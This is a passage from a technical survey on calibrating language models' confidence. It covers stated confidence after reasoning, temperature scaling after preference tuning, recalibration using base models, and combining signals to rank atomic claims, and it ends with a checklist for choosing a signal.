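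Nakkiran and colleagues obtained these results by changing the prompt, so the results don't isolate the effect of reasoning training. Their theory also doesn't predict the effect of reinforcement learning on correct answers. If such training makes slips rarer, it could turn a weak plurality for one answer into a clear majority and reduce the underconfidence. If it leads more traces to the same wrong answer, it would create overconfidence.

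### Stating confidence after long reasoning

The most favourable evidence for reasoning models concerns their stated confidence. In *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) compared six reasoning models with instruct or non-thinking counterparts built on the same four 32-billion-parameter models. They used 1,000 questions from each of six sets. TriviaQA and NonambigQA require short factual answers, and the other four sets are the mathematical and non-mathematical subsets of MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA, two hard multiple-choice tests.

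Each model had to answer the question, reason about its confidence and then choose one of ten levels, from "Almost no chance (0–0.1)" to "Almost certain (0.9–1.0)". Some reasoning models tended to skip the reasoning about confidence, so the researchers inserted an opening sentence that made them do it.

The reasoning models did better than the instruct models on all three measures (ECE, Brier score and AUROC) in 33 of the 36 combinations of model and question set. The table shows three of the model pairs on the factual questions, with the instruct model before each arrow.

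| Questions | Models | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Qwen2.5 → R1-Distill-Qwen | 0.718 → 0.727 | 0.129 → 0.042 | 0.769 → 0.782 |
| TriviaQA | GLM-4 → GLM-Z1 | 0.814 → 0.824 | 0.084 → 0.029 | 0.675 → 0.777 |
| TriviaQA | EXAONE-3.5 → EXAONE-Deep | 0.715 → 0.687 | 0.130 → 0.104 | 0.749 → 0.763 |
| NonambigQA | Qwen2.5 → R1-Distill-Qwen | 0.517 → 0.491 | 0.297 → 0.195 | 0.720 → 0.749 |
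| NonambigQA | GLM-4 → GLM-Z1 | 0.640 → 0.570 | 0.246 → 0.209 | 0.643 → 0.721 |
| NonambigQA | EXAONE-3.5 → EXAONE-Deep | 0.511 → 0.452 | 0.302 → 0.288 | 0.721 → 0.743 |

The claim therefore covers both calibration and ranking, although some AUROC gains are small. Better accuracy can't explain the lower ECE on NonambigQA, because all three reasoning models were less accurate than their counterparts there. This contrasts with the mediation result from SALT, but that analysis concerned token probabilities rather than stated confidence.

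The count of 33 may be slightly wrong. The paper's tables list identical figures for two models, QwQ and Qwen3 in thinking mode, on every question set, so one of the two rows was probably copied by mistake.

All three exceptions were in AUROC on multiple-choice questions. Yoon and colleagues attribute them to the list of answer options. When an overconfident instruct model works out an answer that isn't listed, it picks the closest option and states 85% confidence instead of its usual 95%. Those two confidence levels are enough to flag many errors. A biography has no answer options, so it doesn't provide this cue.

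### Doubts written in the trace

Yoon and colleagues also tested why stated confidence improved. They cut traces off at eleven points, from 0% to 100% of their length, and asked for an answer and a confidence at each point. On the two factual sets, accuracy changed little as the traces got longer, but the reasoning models' confidence scores generally improved steadily. The instruct models showed no consistent improvement.

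In one reasoning trace, for example, R1-Distill-Qwen's answer was correct at every point (the Athenian reformer Cleisthenes), but its confidence changed. Confidence rose when the model wrote that Cleisthenes had created the council of 500, fell when it brought up Pericles as a possible answer, and rose again when it rejected Pericles.

In a further test, they used GPT-4.1 to edit R1-Distill-Qwen's traces and then asked the model for its answer and confidence again. The results on TriviaQA were:

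| Trace | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.042 | 0.782 |
| Without reasoning about confidence | 0.063 | 0.763 |
| Without phrases such as "I think" and "maybe" | 0.109 | 0.837 |
| Without alternatives and backtracking | 0.161 | 0.734 |
| No trace | 0.150 | 0.689 |

Removing the alternatives hurt calibration most and also harmed ranking. Removing the hedging phrases made the model overconfident but improved its ranking, because it then almost always stated either 95% or 65% confidence, and mostly chose 65% for wrong answers. The hedges thus helped the confidence scores match the model's accuracy but didn't help identify its errors.

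Ordinary instruct models also improved when their prompt included three examples of exploratory reasoning. GLM-4's ECE on TriviaQA fell from 0.150 to 0.029, and its AUROC rose from 0.631 to 0.796. Much of the benefit seems to come from writing out and checking alternatives. Reasoning training encourages this, but a prompt can also produce it. Adding "Wait" to make a reasoning model continue did not reliably help.

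Reasoning doesn't always make newer models' stated confidence more reliable. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) compared the confidence that GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 stated before and after solving a problem. Calibration and ranking often improved, but on logic problems Claude's ECE rose from 0.341 to 0.472 and its AUROC fell from 0.767 to 0.695. On TriviaQA, confidence was better calibrated and changed less.

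The two ratings also measure different things, as *CALIBER* (2026) points out. Before reasoning, a model can only estimate how likely it is to solve the problem, while afterwards it can judge the particular answer it has reached. If six of ten attempts succeed, the right confidence beforehand is 0.6 for all ten, but a good rating afterwards should be higher for the six successes than for the four failures. *CALIBER* therefore trains the first rating against a group of attempts and the second against the individual answer. Claude's lower AUROC after reasoning on logic problems is notable because the later rating was based on more information. Evidently, a flawed argument can raise a model's confidence in the wrong answer it supports.

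### From whole answers to single claims

CURE, the method of Liu and Wang described earlier, has the model rate its confidence in individual claims as it reasons. In their example, the model writes that it can't verify a date and gives that claim a confidence of 0.3.

Their results show that reinforcement learning can make these ratings less calibrated even without rewarding confidence or truth. The first stage rewarded claims for being relevant, checkable and faithful to the trace. On biographies, it raised ECE from 0.361 to 0.438, while AUROC barely changed (0.620 to 0.618). The share of true claims fell by only 2.3 percentage points, too little to explain the whole increase in ECE.

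The last stage rewarded true claims but left the confidence tokens out of the update, and both ECE (0.195 to 0.189) and AUROC changed little. Training for correct answers therefore doesn't have to make stated confidence less reliable if the developer excludes those tokens.

None of these experiments compares an ordinary reasoning model with its instruct counterpart on atomic claims, so the effect of a trace on biographies is uncertain. If a model lists *Maalaala Mo Kaya* among Ylona Garcia's shows in its trace, the title's first token may have a probability near 1 in the biography, instead of the 0.30 in the earlier example. The doubt would then be visible only where the title first appeared in the trace, in other traces that left it out, or in a confidence rating that reflected the model's hesitation.

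## How much of the lost signal can be recovered

Trying to repair a tuned model's confidence scores also shows how tuning damaged them. If a simple formula makes the inflated scores reliable again, tuning only distorted the information in them. If no formula works, the repair needs information from another source, such as labelled examples, a second model or a different signal.

Calibration is the easier property to restore, because rescaling the scores without changing their order can fix it but never AUROC.

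### Undoing a power with a temperature

The usual repair is temperature scaling. It raises each option's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they sum to one:

$$p_T(y \mid x) = \frac{p(y \mid x)^{1/T}}{\sum_{y'} p(y' \mid x)^{1/T}}$$

A temperature T above 1 flattens the distribution. The same operation controls randomness in sampling, but here it changes only the reported confidence. A developer normally fits T on labelled questions.

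In one favourable case, the repair is exact. Preference tuning ideally multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by exp(r/β) and rescales. Suppose every answer is a single token and its reward r is c times the log-probability that the reference model gave it. Then

$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{(c/\beta)\log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} \;=\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\,1+c/\beta}$$

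The tuned distribution is the reference distribution raised to the power 1 + c/β and rescaled to sum to 1, so a temperature of 1 + c/β restores it. For example, if c/β is 1.5 and the reference model gives one answer 70% and the only alternative 30%, tuning changes these to 0.7^2.5 = 0.410 and 0.3^2.5 = 0.049, which rescale to 89% and 11%. A temperature of 2.5 turns them back into 70% and 30%.

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues tested temperature scaling on a model they had tuned with RLHF to be helpful and harmless. The model looked badly miscalibrated, but using a temperature of 2.5 for every task largely fixed its calibration on three evaluations. This would be expected if the reward had mostly amplified preferences the base model already had. They called it a quick experiment, gave no derivation, and warned that heavier reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that a temperature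 can't fix.

Temperature scaling never changes which of two claims scores higher when there are only two options, as in P(True), but it sometimes does when there are more. Suppose the reference model gives its leading answer 60% on one question, with the other 40% on a single rival. On a second question, it gives its leading answer 55%, with 15% on each of three rivals. Squaring these probabilities and rescaling them to sum to 1 raises the leading answers to 69% and 82%, which reverses the order of the two questions. A temperature of 2 restores the original order. Temperature scaling can therefore recover a little AUROC on multiple-choice tests, but not on true-or-false verdicts.

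### Distortions that one temperature can't undo

The favourable case requires the reward to grow in proportion to the reference log-probability. In the earlier example, where the reward always favoured the leading answer by the same amount, answers at 60%, 70% and 90% rose to 91.7%, 94.5% and 98.5%. Restoring them requires temperatures of 5.9, 3.4 and 1.9. A single temperature of 3.4 restores the middle answer but leaves the others at 67% and 78%. Subtracting 2 from the log-odds of each score would restore all three, so the scores still contain the information.

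The signal is harder to recover when tuning changes the order of the answers. When the reward favoured the second answer in the 70/30 example, that answer rose from 30% to 76%. No temperature can make the original answer the more likely one again, because raising probabilities to a positive power keeps their order. Even an infinite temperature only makes the two answers equal, so the second answer's confidence can't fall below 50%, although it is right 30% of the time if the reference model was calibrated. With enough labels, a developer could map 76% to 30%, but this would give too little confidence to any answers that reached 76% by ordinary sharpening and deserve more than 30%.

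Answers with several tokens cause another problem, because a program applies the temperature one token at a time. Suppose 60% of a reference model's answers open with token A and split evenly between two wordings, while 40% open with token B and have only one wording. Squaring the probabilities of the three whole answers and rescaling them lowers A's share to 53%. Applying a temperature of 2 to the first token then lowers it further to 51%, instead of restoring the original 60%.

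A temperature fitted on one set of questions may also fail on another. In *BaseCal*, Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026) fitted temperatures to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's short answers on four question sets. ECE was on average 0.089 higher on the other sets than on the one used for fitting. They explain that the temperature depends on the model's accuracy on the fitting set, and accuracy differs between sets.

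### The base model as a reference

If the base model was calibrated, its output can replace the labels in recalibrating the tuned model. In *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025) run both models on unlabelled multiple-choice questions and choose the temperature that brings the tuned model's option probabilities closest to the base model's.

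Luo and colleagues use only questions on which the base and tuned models choose the same answer, because on the others the base model's confidence applies to its own choice, not the tuned model's. Suppose the models disagree on 20% of questions, and on those the tuned model is right 60% of the time and the base model 30%. Copying a calibrated base model's confidence on every question would leave the tuned model underconfident by an average of 0.2 × 0.3, or 6 percentage points. Disagreements also push the temperature up. Luo and colleagues prove that if the base model gives the tuned model's choice less than an equal share (25% with four options), the best-fitting temperature for that question is infinite.

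The table shows the average ECE over the 57 subjects of MMLU.

| Model | No repair | Temperature set by the base model | Temperature set with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.164 | 0.084 | 0.087 |
| Gemma 3 12B Instruct | 0.237 | 0.086 | 0.097 |
| Yi-1.5 34B Chat | 0.162 | 0.095 | 0.086 |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 0.129 | 0.078 | 0.084 |

Using the base model worked about as well as using labels, although MMLU provides few labelled questions per subject for fitting. The base model can come from a different family than the model being calibrated. With Gemma 3 12B as the base model, GPT-4o's expected calibration error (ECE) on medical exam questions fell from 0.212 to 0.070.

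On the same medical questions, versions of Llama 3.1 8B had an ECE of 0.149 after SFT, 0.251 after DPO and 0.252 after a final stage of reinforcement learning. Using the base model to set the temperature reduced these to 0.046, 0.054 and 0.060. This suggests that most of the extra error after DPO came from overly sharp probabilities, which adjusting a single temperature could correct.

The method takes little compute, because both models process the unlabelled questions only once and afterwards only the temperature is needed. Luo and colleagues also report higher accuracy among answers above fixed confidence thresholds, but this doesn't by itself show better ranking. Lowering every score leaves fewer answers above a threshold of 0.9, and those that remain are more accurate even if the order is the same.

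### Scoring the tuned model's answers with the base model

Tan and colleagues go further and take the confidence itself from the base model. The tuned model writes the answer, the base model reads the question and the answer, and the score is the average probability it gives to the answer's N tokens:

$$c(x,y) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} P_{\mathrm{base}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

This requires running a second model of similar size on every answer. A version that needs less computation trains a linear map to predict the base model's final internal state from the tuned model's final internal state for the same text. This state is the list of numbers from which a model computes its next-token probabilities. The base model's output layer then converts the predicted state into probabilities. Training the map requires questions and both models but no labels, and using it adds almost no computation.

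The table compares the methods on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. TriviaQA and Natural Questions call for short free-text answers.

| Score | TriviaQA, ECE / Brier | Natural Questions, ECE / Brier | MMLU, ECE / Brier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned model's probabilities | 0.173 / 0.209 | 0.453 / 0.388 | 0.107 / 0.215 |
| The same, with a temperature fitted on labels | 0.023 / 0.170 | 0.046 / 0.174 | 0.031 / 0.202 |
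| Base model's probabilities | 0.031 / 0.172 | 0.246 / 0.235 | 0.038 / 0.147 |
| Linear map | 0.039 / 0.185 | 0.249 / 0.236 | 0.034 / 0.150 |

On Natural Questions, using the base model removed only about half of the error. This may be partly because averaging over tokens can hide uncertainty about the first token of a name. A base model can be calibrated over meanings even if its average token probability is not.

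Tan and colleagues report ECE and Brier scores as their main results, not AUROC, but we can still infer something about ranking from their table. All four confidence scores apply to the same answers, so accuracy is constant. When two of them have nearly the same ECE, the one with the lower Brier score probably separates right answers from wrong ones better. On TriviaQA, the repaired tuned model and the base model have almost equal Brier scores (0.170 and 0.172), so there is no sign that tuning removed any signal that temperature scaling couldn't restore. On MMLU, the base model's Brier score is much lower (0.147 against 0.202), which suggests that the tuned model's own probabilities had become worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones.

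The linear map almost closes that gap, with a Brier score of 0.150. Its only input is the tuned model's internal state, so the missing information seems to survive there even where the probability of the model's answer no longer reflects it. AUROC would test more directly whether this holds for ranking. Tan and colleagues draw a similar conclusion about calibration, but the other two models they tested don't help, because temperature scaling failed on them on MMLU, leaving ECEs of 0.226 and 0.171.

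Neither method has a published test on atomic claims. The closest test is by Luo and colleagues, whose method reduced the ECE of P(True) from 0.310 to 0.052 for Qwen2.5 32B Instruct on TruthfulQA answers. A claim-level P(True) prompt has the same two options, so the method would apply without modification, but it wouldn't improve AUROC. Tan and colleagues leave long answers to future work. The results on HalluEntity are a reason for caution, because plain probabilities from open models that hadn't written the biographies ranked names and dates only slightly better than chance.

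### Retraining on labelled questions

Xiao and colleagues repair the model itself with calibration-aware fine-tuning. After RLHF or DPO, they train the model again on multiple-choice questions, using the ordinary cross-entropy loss on the correct letter. They used 3,000 labelled questions from MMLU and two similar sets, and trained for five epochs with a memory-saving form of LoRA on two A100 GPUs. They tested the models on other questions from those sets and on ARC-Challenge, a science test they kept out of training. The table gives ECE.

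| Model | Similar questions: before | Temperature | Retrained | ARC: before | Temperature | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (Tulu) | 0.195 | 0.113 | 0.024 | 0.121 | 0.068 | 0.069 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.142 | 0.060 | 0.038 | 0.085 | 0.022 | 0.033 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.156 | 0.067 | 0.054 | 0.133 | 0.116 | 0.023 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.201 | 0.080 | 0.065 | 0.132 | 0.099 | 0.042 |

Retraining beat temperature scaling on all four models when the questions resembled the training data. On ARC-Challenge, retraining was clearly better on two models, while temperature scaling did as well or better on the other two. After retraining, accuracy rose by 1 to 4 points on the similar questions, and the models did about as well as before in comparisons of their general answers, so retraining didn't undo the benefits of preference tuning.

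A second version also trains on the text of the questions and adds a term that moves confidence toward measured accuracy. It raised the Llama model's accuracy on similar questions from 62% to 83%, but its ECE was 0.090 instead of 0.024. Xiao and colleagues argue that a given kind of model can't be perfectly calibrated above a certain accuracy, and that this version exceeds it. In another test, training on the calibration term alone brought ECE close to zero, but accuracy dropped to 25%, the same as guessing among four options.

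Retraining can change the order of scores, so it could improve AUROC, but Xiao and colleagues measured only calibration and accuracy. Retraining is also a poor test of whether preference tuning destroyed information, because the labelled questions add new information. Xiao and colleagues tested only multiple-choice questions and left free text to future work. For claims, the nearest equivalent is to train the model's stated confidence, as LoVeC and CURE do.

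### Combining signals that fail on different claims

Sampling support fails when a model repeats an error in every answer, and self-rating fails when a model gives nearly everything a high number. These failures only partly overlap, so one signal can correct the other. *Atomic Calibration* combined the two signals for Llama 3 8B.

| AUROC on atomic claims | Biographies | LongFact | WildHallu |
|---|---|---|---|
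| Sampling support | 0.831 | 0.773 | 0.820 |
| Self-rating | 0.711 | 0.669 | 0.798 |
| Harmonic mean of the two | 0.840 | 0.796 | 0.870 |
| Weighted average | 0.844 | 0.799 | 0.870 |
| Weighted average adjusted for disagreement | 0.852 | 0.804 | 0.883 |

Combining sampling with self-rating produced the clearest improvement in ranking claims of any of these repairs. On WildHallu, AUROC rose from 0.820 for the better single signal to 0.883 for the best combination, and ECE fell to 0.043, from 0.111 for sampling and 0.053 for self-rating. The harmonic mean, which has no weights to fit, achieved most of the gain in AUROC.

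The adjusted version changes the weight according to the difference between the two scores. If A and B are the scores, α is the weight on A and γ is a small constant such as 0.1, the new weight on A is α + γ(B − A). Multiplying this out gives

$$C = \alpha A + (1-\alpha)B - \gamma (A-B)^2$$

so the adjustment is a penalty for disagreement. With equal weights, scores of 0.4 and 0.6 combine to 0.496, but scores of 0 and 1 combine to 0.40. The plain average gives 0.50 in both cases. The weights in both versions come from a separate labelled set.

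Combining signals of the same kind, such as a self-rating and P(True), did not improve calibration. The study found that such signals correlate more strongly with each other than with signals of the other kind. A simple model shows why this matters. Suppose two signals each have an AUROC of A, and their scores follow normal distributions with the same spread for true and false claims. If ρ is the correlation between them among claims of equal truth, their average has an AUROC of

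$$A_{\text{both}} = \Phi\!\left(\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{1+\rho}}\;\Phi^{-1}(A)\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Two signals with an AUROC of 0.80 reach 0.88 together if ρ is 0, but only 0.81 if ρ is 0.8. Averaging cancels errors only where the two signals make different ones. For the same reason, no combination finds a misconception that the model both repeats in every sample and rates 10 out of 10.

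### Breaking ties between claims

With only a few samples, many true and false claims have the same support, and AUROC counts each tied pair as 0.5. If a second signal decides only these pairs, AUROC rises by the share of pairs that are tied times the amount by which the second signal's accuracy on them exceeds 0.5. If 20% of pairs are tied and the second signal decides 70% of those correctly, the gain is 0.2 × (0.7 − 0.5) = 0.04.

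Jiang and colleagues added stated confidence to support for this purpose. The table gives AUROC on claims about people from FActScore.

| Model and number of samples | Support | Support plus stated confidence | Closeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, 5 | 0.835 | 0.870 | 0.892 |
| GPT-3.5, 10 | 0.852 | 0.879 | 0.898 |
| GPT-4, 5 | 0.812 | 0.827 | 0.843 |
| GPT-4, 10 | 0.839 | 0.838 | 0.855 |
| Llama 3 70B, 5 | 0.801 | 0.817 | 0.857 |
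| Llama 3 70B, 10 | 0.829 | 0.833 | 0.867 |

The gain from stated confidence was smaller with ten samples, as expected with fewer ties, and it disappeared for GPT-4. On a second dataset, PopQA, including stated confidence lowered GPT-4's AUROC with ten samples from 0.771 to 0.762. Simply adding the scores may have caused this drop. With ten samples, support changes in steps of 0.1, so a difference of 0.2 in stated confidence can reverse a correct ranking by support. Sorting by support first and using stated confidence only to break ties would avoid this.

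The closeness score in the last column breaks ties without a second kind of signal. The program builds a graph that links each claim to the answers supporting it, and scores a claim by how few steps separate it from everything else in the graph. Two claims with the same number of supporting answers can score differently if one appears in answers full of widely supported claims. Closeness had the highest AUROC in all six rows. A second sampling signal can therefore be worth adding if it uses information that the first one discards, such as which answers support a claim.

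### Choosing a signal for a given model

No signal wins on every model, so anyone who relies on one should test it on the model in use.

1. Collect claims from the model's own answers. The prompts should resemble those it will receive and cover both familiar and obscure subjects. Label the claims against a source and check some labels by hand. With 200 true and 200 false claims, an AUROC near 0.80 has a margin of error of about 0.04, and somewhat more in practice because claims from the same answer aren't independent.

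2. Divide the labelled answers into two halves, keeping all the claims from one answer together. Use one half to fit temperatures, weights and thresholds, and the other to compare signals.

3. Score every claim by its support in five to ten further answers, by P(True) and by a stated number. Add token probabilities if the system exposes them. P(True) and the stated number both deserve a test, because in the experiments by Jiang and colleagues P(True) ranked the FActScore claims better than stated confidence for GPT-4 (0.756 against 0.701) but worse for GPT-3.5 (0.609 against 0.748). Ask for the number after splitting the answer into claims. When GPT-3.5 did both in one step, the AUROC of its stated confidence was only 0.537. Put each claim in a fresh user message, which in some of the tests by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues brought calibration back to the base model's level or better.

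4. Add the harmonic mean of support and the better self-judgment score. Compare AUROC over all claims and within single answers, and give more weight to the second figure if the task is to find the false claim in a text.

5. If people will see the scores as percentages, fit a temperature or another increasing function to the chosen signal and check its ECE on the second half. A program that only removes the lowest-scoring claims can skip this step.

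6. After a model update, collect and label new answers, because the new model makes different errors, and repeat the comparison. The best signal may have changed. In Tan and colleagues' tests of OLMo 2 7B on TriviaQA, the ECE of token probabilities rose from 0.163 after SFT to 0.212 at the end of training, while that of stated confidence fell from 0.300 to 0.205. Refit any threshold or temperature as well. Before the new labels are ready, compare how many claims receive the top score and how many appear in every sample. A sharp rise in either is a warning that more claims now tie.
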